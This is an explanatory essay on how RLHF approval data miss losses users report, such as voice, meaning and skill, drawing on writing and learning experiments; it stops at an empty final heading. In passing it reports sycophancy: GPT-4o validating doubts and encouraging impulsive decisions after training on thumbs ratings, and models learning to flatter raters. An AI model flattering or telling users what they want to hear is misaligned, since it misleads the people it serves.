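# When people approve an AI's output but report a loss to themselves: recording and using both answers in human feedback

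## How approval is collected and what it leaves out

Companies that build AI chatbots train them partly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's replies or pick the better of two, and the company adjusts the model to produce more of what people preferred. The resulting data usually show whether someone liked an output, but seldom whether that person also lost something because of it, such as their own voice in their writing or a skill they used to practice.

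Suppose someone asks a chatbot to fix the grammar in a draft email. The reply is polished and free of errors, so the person clicks the thumbs-up and sends it, but later tells a colleague that it doesn't really sound like them. Both reactions can be sincere, since the email is better written and also less theirs, but the company receives only the click. This example is invented but plausible. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) report in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* that heavy users of an AI writing tool more often found the result not in their voice, and that models told to correct only grammar still changed what essays meant.

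### Thumbs, scales and choices

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down gives one bit of information about one reply. A rating scale, typically 1 to 5, gives a little more. The pairwise choice, in which a rater sees two replies to the same prompt and picks one, matters most for training. ChatGPT has shown users two replies side by side to collect these choices, and the public comparison site Arena also lets users choose a tie. An early interface at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used an eight-point scale between the two replies, with no option for a tie.

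According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the usual practice is to train on the choices and keep the ratings as side information. Even answers on an eight-step scale are reduced to "A" or "B" before training, so a rater who could hardly decide leaves the same record as one who was certain.

Companies also infer approval from what users do. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict whether a user of Meta's chat characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger would continue the conversation within ten minutes, or would react to a message with a heart or a thumb.

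Researchers have built training methods around richer forms of feedback, such as written critiques and labels on individual words or phrases. A user could write "this isn't how I talk" in a critique, which would at least record the complaint. But such feedback is harder to collect, and developers don't use it much in practice, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of an accompanying course.

### From choices to a score

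During training, a chatbot writes far more replies than people could read, so developers train a reward model on human ratings or choices to score outputs, and use its scores to guide training. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) describes the standard sequence, in which developers fine-tune a raw language model on example answers, fit the reward model to people's comparisons, and then train the chatbot toward replies that score higher, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

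The link between choices and scores is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If reply A has score r_A and reply B has score r_B, the probability that a rater chooses A is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

Equal scores give a probability of one half. The larger A's lead, the closer the probability comes to 1.

Now take 100 people who compare two edits of the same email, and let 60 of them choose A. Fitting the scores means making the recorded choices as probable as possible, or in the form programmers use, minimizing −60 ln P − 40 ln(1 − P). That expression is smallest at P = 0.6. Write d for the gap r_A − r_B and solve:

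0.6 = 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), so exp(−d) = 0.4 / 0.6, so d = ln(1.5) ≈ 0.41

A working reward model is a neural network that developers fit to many prompts at once, so it would only come near this figure, but its input is the same. If the 60 people who chose A were also asked whether the edit still sounds like them, perhaps none would complain, or perhaps 50 would. The gap is 0.41 either way, because the formula has no term for the second answer.

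A loss can still affect the score. Someone who cares about their voice may choose B because it keeps more of it, and that choice counts. But the reward model combines this reason with all the others in a single number, and nobody can separate it out afterwards. Lambert lists what goes into that number: helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length and taste, along with the rater's psychology and the interface they used.

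The loss can also drop out completely. If each score is quality minus the loss to the writer's voice, and both edits cause the same loss c, then r_A = q_A − c and r_B = q_B − c. The gap between the scores is q_A − q_B, even if every rater felt the loss keenly. This is probably common, since the two candidates usually come from the same model or close relatives of it and are likely to flatten a writer's style in similar ways. A choice between them shows which one is better, but not whether the writer would rather have had neither.

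*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model built at Meta from a single kind of reaction, the hearts that users left on chatbot messages. About 0.1% of messages received a heart, so the team raised the share of messages with hearts to 10% in a training set of a million examples. The model estimated the probability that a reply would receive a heart. Every message without one counted as a zero, whether the user disliked it, felt mildly pleased or never reacted to anything.

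### Approval, loss and considered judgment

Four quantities tend to run together when people talk about whether users "like" an AI system. The email shows how they differ.

| Quantity | What it is | In the email case |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | A favorable rating of an output: a thumbs-up, a high score, or a choice of it over another output | The thumbs-up |
| Reported loss | A cost to themselves that people state when asked | "It doesn't sound like me" |
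| Measured loss | A cost shown by something other than the person's own statement | A comparison of drafts shows that "I might come" became "I will come" |
| Reflective judgment | The verdict a person gives after considering the costs, the alternatives or the later results | "Fine for work email, but I'd write to my sister myself" |

Divergence means the same person approves an output and reports a loss from it. The remark to the colleague counts as a reported loss only if someone asks the person about losses, and ordinary feedback forms don't include that question.

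Neither kind of loss is a reliable proxy for the other. A writer may feel that an edit has taken over their email even though a comparison shows that only three commas moved. Another may be delighted with an edit without noticing that it commits them to a meeting. Neither kind of loss shows whether the person approves of the edit overall. Many people would give up a little of their voice to get a reply, and they may be right to.

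People also tend to give feedback before they have acted on an output or checked its claims, as *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) observes. Quick judgments rely on whatever is easiest to see, such as how fluently a text reads, and a grammar fix improves fluency. People may reach the same judgment after reflection, but we can't tell from the first click whether they would.

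### What people lose, and when they can tell

Three losses matter most here.

A person can approve a text and still report a loss of authorship, meaning that it no longer sounds like them or feels like their own. Psychologists call the feeling that a piece of work is one's own "psychological ownership." People can usually notice this loss as soon as they read the text, if they read it before sending it.

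**Skill.** The person gets worse at doing something without help, or never learns to. A single grammar fix does no detectable harm, but the loss builds up over months without practice and shows when the tool is unavailable. A user can therefore worry about the loss when rating an output but can hardly observe it.

The system sometimes makes unwanted changes to what the person meant, such as removing a hedge or turning a request into a demand. The person can catch these changes immediately by comparing the edit with the draft, but may well miss them when reading only the edit, because a well-written sentence with the wrong meaning looks like any other sentence.

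Users' ratings seem to depend heavily on whether they notice a harm. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined more than 500,000 conversations that Claude users had rated. The share of thumbs-up was above average where the transcript showed a user taking on a false belief from the AI, but well below average where users had acted on the AI's suggestions against their own values. This comparison is imperfect because the researchers often identified the second group by the regret users expressed, which nearly guarantees low ratings, and because each rating covers a whole conversation. Still, approval was not visibly lower when users had not recognized the harm.

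Some losses aren't harms. Sharma and colleagues don't consider people disempowered when GPS leaves them unable to navigate by the stars, because people don't need that skill to see the world accurately or act on their values. People will disagree about whether the same is true of writing a plain email, and a grammar checker can't settle that for them.

### Whose work is at stake

In the email case, the person who rates the edit also signs the email. Much training data comes from people rating output that isn't for their own use. According to Lambert, professional workforces produce the preference datasets for the most popular language models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 states that the company engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection", among other tasks. At Meta, Nie and colleagues showed trained annotators someone else's conversation with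 a chat character and asked them to rank the possible next replies by how engaging they were.

An annotator like this can judge whether an email is clear or polite. But they didn't write the draft, so the edit can't take away their voice or make their grammar worse through lack of practice. If a form asked them whether the edit still sounds like them, any answer would be invalid. They can partly judge unwanted changes. If they have both versions, they can see that the meaning changed, but only the writer can tell whether the change was welcome. Some annotators do write their own prompts, as in Meta's second setup, where they chatted with the characters directly. That is closer to real use, but they are still writing for the job, and nobody has to deal with the consequences of the email.

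Lambert mentions an open question, inspired by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should also rate the replies. People tend to favor replies that agree with them or flatter them, and models trained on such ratings learn to do both, which researchers call sycophancy. Having someone else rate the replies may well reduce sycophancy, but it also excludes the only person who could have reported a loss of authorship or skill.

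In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then its main ChatGPT model, whose training included a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became conspicuously eager to please, validating doubts and encouraging impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) attributes the failure to several changes that together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The user ratings were one of those changes, so the episode is evidence against relying on them heavily but not much evidence against using them at all.

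Han and colleagues argue instead that a company that wants to serve users should learn from them, because annotators follow guidelines written by researchers and everyday users have other priorities. In a live test, the most aggressive version of their heart-trained model received 28% more hearts but scored lower on helpfulness. Pushing too hard on the heart score could also produce repetitive closing lines such as "Bye! Sending Love!" The hearts clustered in a few areas, including personal writing, where losing one's own voice matters most. Meta was therefore getting feedback on this writing from the users themselves, but the button could record only approval.

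### How much training still depends on human ratings

Human ratings play a smaller part in training than they did when RLHF was new. In mathematics and programming, developers can check answers automatically. For open-ended writing, *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) combines scores from written criteria, checks in code and an overall grade. Three ordinary users provide the human part of its preference check, and their judgments serve only as a sanity check. In such a pipeline, the person who will use the text can report neither approval nor loss during training.

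Sharma and colleagues, a team of four with two members from Anthropic, wrote in 2026 that human feedback still plays a central role in post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant, alongside synthetic data that companies generate from written principles. Nie and colleagues used annotators' preferences as the primary reward signal and gave predictions of user behavior a supporting role because they found the behavioral data too noisy.

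The training-data summaries that AI companies now publish for European regulators don't give the amount of human feedback used. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the material for reinforcement learning and states that chats users rated with a thumbs up or down may be used in training. It doesn't specify how much of the preference data came from people and how much from other models. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) covers user interactions, vendor-created data and synthetic data, but gives no figure for human ratings. Lambert's textbook describes the balance between human and AI preferences in the latest models as unknown.

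Approval also influences which models are released. OpenAI first tests a candidate model on a small group of users and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and usage. Some expert testers had said the April 2025 update felt slightly off, but the users in its trial liked it, and the company launched it.

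## Writers who are satisfied but say the text is not in their voice

In March 2026, Abdulhai and colleagues published an experiment that asked the same people about both approval and loss. They recruited 100 native English speakers in the United States through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in research, and asked each to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. Forty-five wrote without AI. The other 55 had a chat window with gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and could use it as much or as little as they liked. Of these, 27 relied on it heavily to write the essay, and 28 ignored it or asked it only for information and advice.

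Everyone then answered the same short questionnaire. The table compares the heavy users with the no-AI group.

| Item | What the answer describes | Heavy users against the no-AI group |
|---|---|---|
| "I was satisfied with the essay" | The essay | No significant difference |
| "I felt the essay was written in my voice" | The match between essay and writer | Lower, t(69) = 5.799, p < 0.001 |
| "How creative do you feel you were in writing the essay?" | The writer | Lower, t(69) = 2.110, p = 0.0385 |
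| "Writing this essay was a struggle for me" | The effort | No significant difference |

A t value gives the distance between two averages in standard errors, and anything beyond about 2 counts as significant at the usual 5% level. The 69 is the number of people compared minus two, so one of the 72 answers is apparently missing. Adjusting for the size of the groups turns each t value into a gap in standard deviations, the ordinary spread of answers from person to person:

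voice: 5.799 × √(1/27 + 1/45) ≈ 1.4

creativity: 2.110 × √(1/27 + 1/45) ≈ 0.5

A gap of 1.4 is very large for a questionnaire. The 28 light users, by contrast, scored about the same as the no-AI group on every item. On their project page, Abdulhai and colleagues call it a "paradox of preferences" that the heavy users were satisfied but reported less voice and less creativity.

The heavy users' essays also took a clear position less often. The researchers used GPT-4o to classify the essays as for, against or neutral, and the neutral share was 68.9% higher in relative terms among heavy users than in the no-AI group. If 30% of the unaided essays had been neutral, for example, about 51% of the heavy users' essays would have been. The researchers infer that the AI-written essays failed to convey what people actually thought. This may be right, but people with no firm view on the topic may also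 have been the most willing to let the AI write the essay. The questionnaire before the task can't rule this out, because it covered writing habits and attitudes to AI but not money and happiness.

### Edits to essays by other people

The heavy users had no unaided draft to compare with the finished essay. To measure how AI editing changes a text, Abdulhai and colleagues used 86 essays about self-driving cars from 2021, before chatbots were in wide use. Each essay came with a first draft, an expert's comments and the writer's own revision. The team had three models (gpt-5-mini, gemini-2.5-flash and claude-haiku) revise the first drafts, then compared the models' revisions with the human ones.

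They compared meaning with embeddings, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar content are close together. The models' revisions moved the essays further than the human revisions did, and in much the same direction, while the human revisions varied in direction. When asked for a general revision, the models cut pronouns by 40 to 60%, which removed much of the first person. When asked to fix only the grammar, they sometimes still changed an essay's claims, and the changes tended to favor self-driving cars.

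The grammar result is the most striking, because a writer who asks for a grammar fix has asked for nothing else. But the average shift was small, and in these essays a grammar check usually changed far less than the other kinds of revision did. When the prompt said only to revise the essay for grammar, the shift on one embedding measure was 0.010 to 0.013 across the three models. It rose to 0.033 for gemini-2.5-flash and 0.042 for gpt-5-mini when the prompt also included the expert's comments, but those comments contained advice on improving the essay, so a model that acted on them was partly following instructions. The "minimal" edits moved the essays much further than the grammar edits did, but few people would call them minimal, because the prompt told the model to "rewrite this essay" at a similar length.

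Nobody asked the writers from 2021 what they thought of the AI versions, and some might have welcomed the changes. The 86 essays therefore provide a measured loss but no record of whether the writers approved. For the money essays, writers approved of the output and reported a loss, but there is no draft to check against.

### Heavy use was a choice

Random assignment decided who had access to the AI, but the 27 heavy users chose to rely on it. They may have disliked writing, or wanted to finish quickly and collect their $8. Some people in the no-AI group would have relied on it too, but the comparison is between the heavy users and all 45 people in that group.

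The light users offer a partial check. Because assignment was random, about half of the no-AI group should be people who would have become heavy users if they had been given the AI. The light users scored about the same as the no-AI group as a whole. If asking for a little advice barely changed their answers, the would-be heavy users in the no-AI group must also have scored about average, so the comparison is fairer than it looks.

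With 28 people, though, "about the same" is imprecise. The light users could have been almost half a standard deviation above the no-AI average without the difference reaching significance, and the would-be heavy users would then have been about as far below it before using the AI. For voice, that would still leave a gap of about 0.9. For satisfaction, a difference of that size could hide a real rise or a real fall.

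Answers to the effort item hint that something like this happened. Heavy users reported about as much struggle as people who wrote every word themselves, which is odd unless the heavy users find writing harder to begin with.

The items also measure different things. A person who handed over most of the drafting can be pleased with the essay and truthfully say that they weren't very creative. The voice item is closer to the satisfaction item because both concern the text, but a person who disagrees that the essay is in their voice hasn't said that they mind. The essay was for strangers, on a topic somebody else chose, and plenty of people wouldn't care whether it sounded like them. The answer is a reported loss only if the writer wanted their voice in the essay, and no item measured that.

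### What "no significant difference" leaves open

The claim of a paradox depends on satisfaction staying level, and with groups this small the experiment could easily have missed a moderate fall. The smallest true gap that a test has an 80% chance of detecting is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(1/27 + 1/45) ≈ 0.68 standard deviations.

The 1.96 is the threshold for significance at the 5% level, and the 0.84 is the extra margin needed to clear that threshold four times out of five. If heavy use really lowered satisfaction by 0.5, the estimated size of the creativity gap, the experiment would have had only about a 54% chance of detecting the drop.

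A fall in satisfaction as large as the fall in voice would almost certainly have shown up. With these groups, a nonsignificant result means the observed gap was below about 0.49, and its 95% confidence interval can't extend much beyond 0.97. So satisfaction probably fell by less than voice did, if it fell at all. This finding is useful but weaker than the project page's statement that heavy users are "nevertheless equally satisfied with the results."

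Researchers need an equivalence test to support the word "equally." An ordinary test assumes that there is no difference and checks whether the data contradict this, so a small or noisy study can easily miss a real difference. An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that there is a difference large enough to matter. The researchers first choose the smallest difference that would matter to them, say 0.3 standard deviations. They then run two one-sided tests, one to rule out a fall of at least that size and one to rule out a rise, which is equivalent to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −0.3 and 0.3.

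The money-essay experiment would fail this test whatever people had answered. With 27 and 45 people, the 90% interval extends about 1.67 × 0.243 ≈ 0.41 on either side of the observed gap. Even if the two averages had been identical, the interval would have run from −0.41 to 0.41. If there is truly no difference, an 80% chance of passing requires about

2 × (1.645 + 1.28)² / 0.3² ≈ 190 people per group.

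A researcher interested only in divergence could use fewer people, about 140 per group, because they would only need to rule out a fall in satisfaction. A rise would strengthen the contrast with lost voice.

The choice of 0.3 is a judgment. A company that sells a writing tool may care about a fall of 0.1, and ruling that out would take about nine times as many people. Researchers have to set the margin before they see the results, or they can pick one that suits the results.

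### Averages cannot count people

Even if a much larger experiment showed equal satisfaction and a large loss of voice, it wouldn't show how many individuals were satisfied and also lost their voice. Group averages can hide that combination or suggest it where it is rare.

Take 100 writers, of whom 80 are satisfied and 50 report a loss. If the 20 dissatisfied writers all report a loss, the other 30 losses must fall among satisfied people, so 30 do both. If all 50 people who report a loss are satisfied, the number is 50. The two percentages allow anything in between. In general, for a satisfied share A and a share L that reports a loss,

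the lowest possible overlap is A + L − 1, or zero if that is negative, and the highest is the smaller of A and L.

If half the writers are satisfied and half report a loss, the share who do both can be anywhere from zero to 50%. If it is zero, the tool suits half its users and fails the other half. If it is 50%, every satisfied writer also reports a loss, and no dissatisfied writer does. A company would respond very differently to these two situations, but it can't tell from the separate percentages which one it is in.

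An average rating contains even less information than a percentage. On a five-point scale, an average of 4 may mean that everyone chose 4, or that three quarters chose 5 and the rest chose 1.

The voice gap is so large that some overlap is still likely. If the ratings followed bell curves with equal spread, about 92% of the heavy users would fall below the no-AI average for voice. If 80% of them were also satisfied, at least 72% would be both satisfied and below that average. But a below-average rating doesn't necessarily mean a loss. If the no-AI average was 4.5 out of 5, a person who answered 4 still agreed that the essay was in their voice.

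Each of the 27 people answered both items, so counting those who were satisfied but said the text was not in their voice would take minutes with the individual answers. Abdulhai and colleagues released code for their experiments, and the consent form allowed them to publish parts of the cleaned dataset. But the paper's Hugging Face listing links to no dataset, and the published results compare groups. A four-cell table (satisfied or not, in my voice or not) would show whether the paradox occurs in individual writers or only in the group averages.

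### When researchers assign the way of using AI

Penn State's *Passive AI use at work increases feelings of work meaninglessness, study finds* describes an experiment on office writing by Yidan Yin and three colleagues. They recruited about 270 professionals in human resources, communications and management and gave them writing tasks that resembled their jobs. They avoided self-selection by assigning each person to write without AI, develop ideas together with an AI, or copy and paste its output. Everyone answered a set of questions, then wrote a second text without AI and answered the same questions again.

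After the first task, people who had pasted AI text reported nearly 20% less ownership than people who had written by hand. Their sense that the work was meaningful fell by nearly 10%, and so did their confidence that they could do the task without AI. But their enjoyment of the task and satisfaction with the result rose by as much as 29%. People who had collaborated with the AI gave about the same answers on ownership, meaning and confidence as those who had worked alone.

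This is better evidence than the money essays that group averages for approval and ownership can diverge. The researchers created the difference between the groups, and approval rose while ownership fell, so the conclusion doesn't depend on treating a non-significant result as equality. The result also fits the light users in the earlier experiment, who used AI for advice and kept their voice.

However, the instructions limit what we can conclude from the ownership result. People who have just pasted a text because a researcher told them to are being accurate when they say it doesn't feel like theirs. Some of them would never have done this at work, and they may feel the loss more than people who paste by choice. And since these are again averages, the most satisfied people may not be the ones who reported the lowest ownership.

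In the second task, people who had pasted AI text in the first were 21% less satisfied with what they wrote by hand than people who had written by hand both times. They were rating the new text, not reconsidering the first. Their own writing probably looked worse, or felt like more of a chore, next to what the AI had just done for them. Their confidence and sense of meaning also stayed lower, but the whole session lasted only 20 to 30 minutes, so this is little evidence of how they would feel over the following week.

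Two other recent experiments partly support this. *Beyond Performance* (Lopez-Rodriguez, Alakbarli and colleagues, 2026), a conference poster on 408 participants, reports that doing a task with AI reduced people's sense of meaning and ownership, though less so among those who were happy in their jobs. In *Who Owns the Text?* (2026), writers who received generic AI suggestions averaged 4.8 to 5.5 out of 7 on satisfaction across three versions of the setup, compared with 4.5 to 4.9 for those who received none, but the texts written with suggestions scored slightly lower on quality.

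People might find less meaning in a task simply because they know a machine was involved, whatever they did themselves. Nikolova, Milanova and Wang (2026), in *When AI Does the Work*, tested this by asking more than 3,600 people in the United States and the Netherlands to rate slogans for a public health campaign. Everyone saw the same slogans, but the researchers told some that an AI had written them and others that a human professional had. The AI label lowered the meaning people found in the task by only about 0.07 standard deviations. Nobody had their own writing replaced, but if the small effect carries over to office writing, most of the fall in meaning among the people who pasted AI text came from having so little left to do.

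### Voice, ownership and control

These experiments don't all measure the same loss. *Owning what one did not make*, a theoretical article on creative work with AI, separates psychological ownership from agency (I made it happen) and responsibility (I answer for it). A person can have one without the others. The article cites an earlier experiment in which people felt little ownership of AI-generated text but still declared themselves its author. A form with only the question "Are you the author?" would not record their loss.

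In *Authorship Drift* (Park, Arvi and colleagues, 2026), 302 people wrote an argumentative essay with an AI chatbot and had a chance of double pay for the best essays. After each exchange, they rated how confident they were that they could finish alone and how much they trusted the AI to help. At the end, they answered the question "How much do you feel like you are the author of the resulting text?" and another about whether they had felt in control.

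Confidence tended to fall as the exchanges went on, while trust in the AI rose. People whose confidence fell were more likely to ask the AI to edit their text directly, and such requests were associated with lower authorship. People whose confidence held steady reported more authorship and also scored higher on a measure of authorship based on how much AI output they used. But everyone in the study had access to the AI, so some of the fall in confidence may come from the strain of writing a timed essay. Participants also chose their own requests, so asking for direct edits may weaken authorship, or people who have stopped caring about the essay may ask for more of them.

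A pilot study suggests that tighter limits on AI use could protect authorship. In *Effects of Varying LLM Access on Essay Writing Behavior*, Christenson, de Langis and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 24 students, eight per group, to write without AI, with at most three short AI replies, or with unlimited AI. Five of the eight students with limited access (62.5%) would submit the essay as their own independent work, compared with two of the eight with unlimited access (25%). Essay grades were nearly identical. If access made no difference, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 31% of the time.

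The question also mixes ownership with the fear of breaking university rules. The remaining six students with unlimited access were all unsure, and none in that group said no. The limited chatbot also had instructions to give general guidance and encourage students to develop their own ideas, so the kind of help differed as well as the amount. Two writing consultants gave the grades, so the grades don't show whether the students approved of the result.

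### Writers who report no loss

Some writers who start from an AI draft end up with a text that feels like theirs. In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked people to write texts in which personal style mattered to them, such as wedding vows, apologies and eulogies. The 81 participants in the final analysis each wrote two texts alone. For four other texts, they listed details to include, received an AI draft of about 150 words and edited it for at least two minutes to make it sound like themselves.

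They rated the edited drafts just as representative of their style as the texts they had written alone. The gap was 0.01 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.17 to 0.19, well inside the 0.3 margin used above. This result does support the word "equal" if one accepts that margin after the fact, since the comparison was exploratory and the researchers hadn't set one in advance. The study achieved this precision with only 81 people partly because each rated both kinds of text, which removes much of the variation between people.

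Approval and voice also moved together here. Before editing, the drafts felt clearly less like the writers, and the edited versions scored about half a standard deviation higher on both personal style and usability. Writers found a text more usable the more it felt like them. This makes sense for wedding vows, which should sound like the person saying them. The money essays could lose some of the writer's voice and still serve their purpose just as well.

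A computer measure of style did not match the writers' judgments. It placed the edited texts much closer to AI writing than to the same people's unaided writing. Baumler and colleagues suggest that the writers may have overlooked traces of the AI's style, or that the measure may respond to features people don't consider part of their voice. The correlation between the measure and the writers' judgments was positive but weak (r = 0.244), which fits either explanation. The comparison may also exaggerate the gap, because each person's unaided texts were for different tasks, and the same person may write an apology and vows in different styles.

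If the writers overlooked something, the measured loss is real, and asking them about voice would not reveal it. If the measure doesn't capture what matters, there may be no loss, and warning writers that their vows still sound like AI would only get in the way. A friend who knows the writer well could help settle this, but no friend saw the texts. The participants had invented the personal details to protect their privacy, and none of the vows or apologies reached the person they were meant for. When asked how they would handle such writing in future, 58 of the 81 chose to edit an AI draft again, 20 preferred to write alone, and 3 would use the draft as it came.

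## Skill loss: what users can report and what only a test shows

Writers can reread an edited text and decide whether it sounds like them. A skill is harder to inspect, because a finished essay or program looks the same whether or not its author could have produced it alone. Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, separates the immediate output, Y, from what a person can do without AI before and after a period of use, K₀ and K₁. The change in skill is

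ΔK = K₁ − K₀

Companies' records of chatbot use contain the AI's output (Y) but no measure of the user's skill before (K₀) or after (K₁) using the chatbot. A thumbs-up rates the output, and the output can deserve that rating whether the change in the user's skill (ΔK) is positive or negative.

People may notice that they have gotten worse at a skill, because they remember being better. It is much harder for them to notice that they learned less than they would have without the AI, since they can't learn the same thing for the first time again under different conditions. Researchers can detect this second loss only by comparing people who had AI with people who didn't.

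### Learning a programming library

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 programmers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for running several tasks at once. A randomly chosen half worked with a GPT-4o assistant that could write the complete solution on request. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two coding tasks, could search the web, and was told to finish as fast as possible. They then took a 14-question quiz on concepts, reading code and finding bugs, without using AI.

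The AI group scored 0.74 standard deviations lower. This estimate is imprecise because the study had so few people, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 1.3. Anthropic, which hosted the research, gives the averages as 50% and 67%, a gap of 17 percentage points. Shen and Tamkin report a raw gap of 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. The AI group also wasn't significantly faster at the coding tasks.

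After the quiz, both groups reported high enjoyment of the experience. The AI group found the coding tasks easier but reported learning less. Shen and Tamkin show these exploratory results only as charts, without printed averages or significance tests, so the size of the difference in reported learning is uncertain.

Still, the AI group's self-assessment was in the right direction, but they gave it just after taking a quiz on which they got about half the points. Nobody asked them before the quiz, when they had only working code to judge by. Their written comments also came after the quiz. Nine people in the AI group left comments, and five of them regretted how little they had taken in. One felt they "got lazy", and another called the session fun and wished they had paid more attention to Trio's syntax. That comment comes close to divergence within one person, although the person was praising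 the session and not the code.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the AI users into six patterns of use. Twelve people had the AI write the code, handed over more and more of the work, or relied on it to fix their errors. They averaged about 33% on the quiz. The other twelve, who asked about concepts or wanted explanations along with the code, averaged about 69%, roughly the same as the group without AI. The loss therefore seems confined to the first twelve. But people chose how to use the assistant, and weaker programmers may have relied on it more.

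### Fractions, reading and giving up

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, tested skills that most adults already have, whereas nobody in the previous experiment knew Trio beforehand. They recruited 1,222 people for three experiments and analyzed the results of 1,058. Some participants, chosen at random, solved a series of problems with GPT-5 in a sidebar, and the rest worked without AI. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone the same three problems.

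| Experiment | Solved, after AI | Solved, no AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably overstates the gap. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but anyone with AI could pass that check by copying answers. Together with an attention check, this rule removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only 6 of the 191 with it. In the second experiment, the researchers screened people with an unaided pretest instead. The gap in solved problems shrank to 0.20 standard deviations, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

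Skipped problems counted as unsolved, and in both fraction experiments they made up about half of the AI group's extra failures. A person who skips a problem may still know how to solve it, and a session of about 15 minutes can hardly have made people forget fractions. Pay didn't depend on correct answers, and someone who has just lost a tool that did the work may not feel like doing it by hand. Liu and colleagues see this loss of persistence as a harm in itself, because persistence predicts later learning. That's a fair concern if the loss lasts, but nobody tested the participants again the next day.

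At the end of the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had used the AI mainly to get answers, 27% for hints or clarification, and 12% not at all. The people who got answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who got hints, 89% for those who ignored the AI, and 77% for the group without AI. The people who ignored the AI had worked without help, just like the comparison group, so their higher score must come mostly from who they were. The groups had similar pretest scores, but the pretest had only three easy problems and could easily have missed a difference in ability or motivation. The hint users may also have been stronger from the start, so their scores don't establish that asking for hints is better than asking for answers.

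### When people learned more with AI

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found a gain. They gave 211 undergraduates at Middlebury College up to 35 minutes to learn about one topic (blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing) and write an essay on it. A randomly chosen half could use any AI tool. Everyone then took a short test without AI, and about a week later they took another test and wrote another essay, also without AI.

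Students with access to AI scored 6.7 percentage points higher on the first test, or 0.27 standard deviations. A week later they were still 5.1 points ahead, which was also 0.27 standard deviations because scores varied less on the second test. Some of the first gain may come from cheating, since students in the AI group were 12.6 percentage points more likely to break the rules during that test. Contractor and Reyes estimate that cheating explains at most about a third of the first gain.

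As in the programming study, the gain depended on how students used the AI. Students who had the AI do the work wrote essays about half a standard deviation better while they had it, but this advantage was gone a week later. Students who used it mainly for explanations kept most of their gain on the knowledge tests. Even the students who delegated the work didn't score below the group without AI, so the result is not simply a milder version of the loss Shen and Tamkin found.

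*Coach not crutch* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025) reports gains in writing from three much larger experiments. In the first, 2,238 people took a short lesson on five principles of professional writing, such as using fewer words. Some then practiced by rewriting a cover letter with an AI tool, some practiced without it, and some didn't practice. Those who used the tool typed only about a quarter as much during practice as those who practiced alone, but they scored 0.38 standard deviations higher on a new letter without AI. The advantage was just as large a day later.

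The scoring somewhat favored the tool, because raters judged the letters on the same five principles that the tool applied. Other raters, who only chose which applicant they would rather interview, preferred the AI-trained writers by a smaller margin. Those writers' letters won 54% of comparisons, compared with 50% for people who had practiced alone. In the next experiment, people who practiced with AI scored 0.20 standard deviations higher on the five principles than people who received feedback from professional editors, but the two groups did equally well with the interview raters.

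### Why the results differ

Finished answers, and not only hints, can build skill. In the third cover-letter experiment, some people only looked at a letter the AI had written and couldn't edit it, yet they improved as much as those who practiced with the tool. A finished letter shows what the learner needs to copy, such as short sentences and a clear layout. But the answer to a fraction problem is just a number, and working code may reveal little to someone who doesn't read it. Lira and colleagues make the same point about mathematics and programming, and I think it is the best single explanation of the conflict.

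The participants also had different reasons to learn. Shen and Tamkin paid a flat fee and told people to work fast. Liu and colleagues told people that their pay didn't depend on correct answers, and took the AI away without notice. The Middlebury students knew that assessments were coming, and each correct answer earned them a ticket in a $100 lottery. They also had little reason to rush. With AI, they studied for the same total time but shifted about 5% of it from writing to reading and searching. Contractor and Reyes acknowledge that many students at home would spend the saved time on something else.

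Researchers have to assign the kind of help students get to separate the tool's effect from that of the user's choices. Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and colleagues did this with nearly a thousand high school mathematics students in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024). According to Fan, students with an ordinary chatbot did 48% better on practice problems than students without AI, but 17% worse on a later unaided exam. Students whose chatbot gave hints instead of solutions did 127% better in practice and showed no detectable deficit or gain on the exam. This is stronger evidence for hints than the fraction experiment provides, at least in mathematics.

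Losses are not the usual result. Contractor and Reyes compared their estimates with 22 others from 13 randomized experiments and found an average gain of 0.18 standard deviations. But many of those experiments used specially designed tutors, so the average is weak evidence of what happens when people use an ordinary chatbot to finish their work.

### What people noticed

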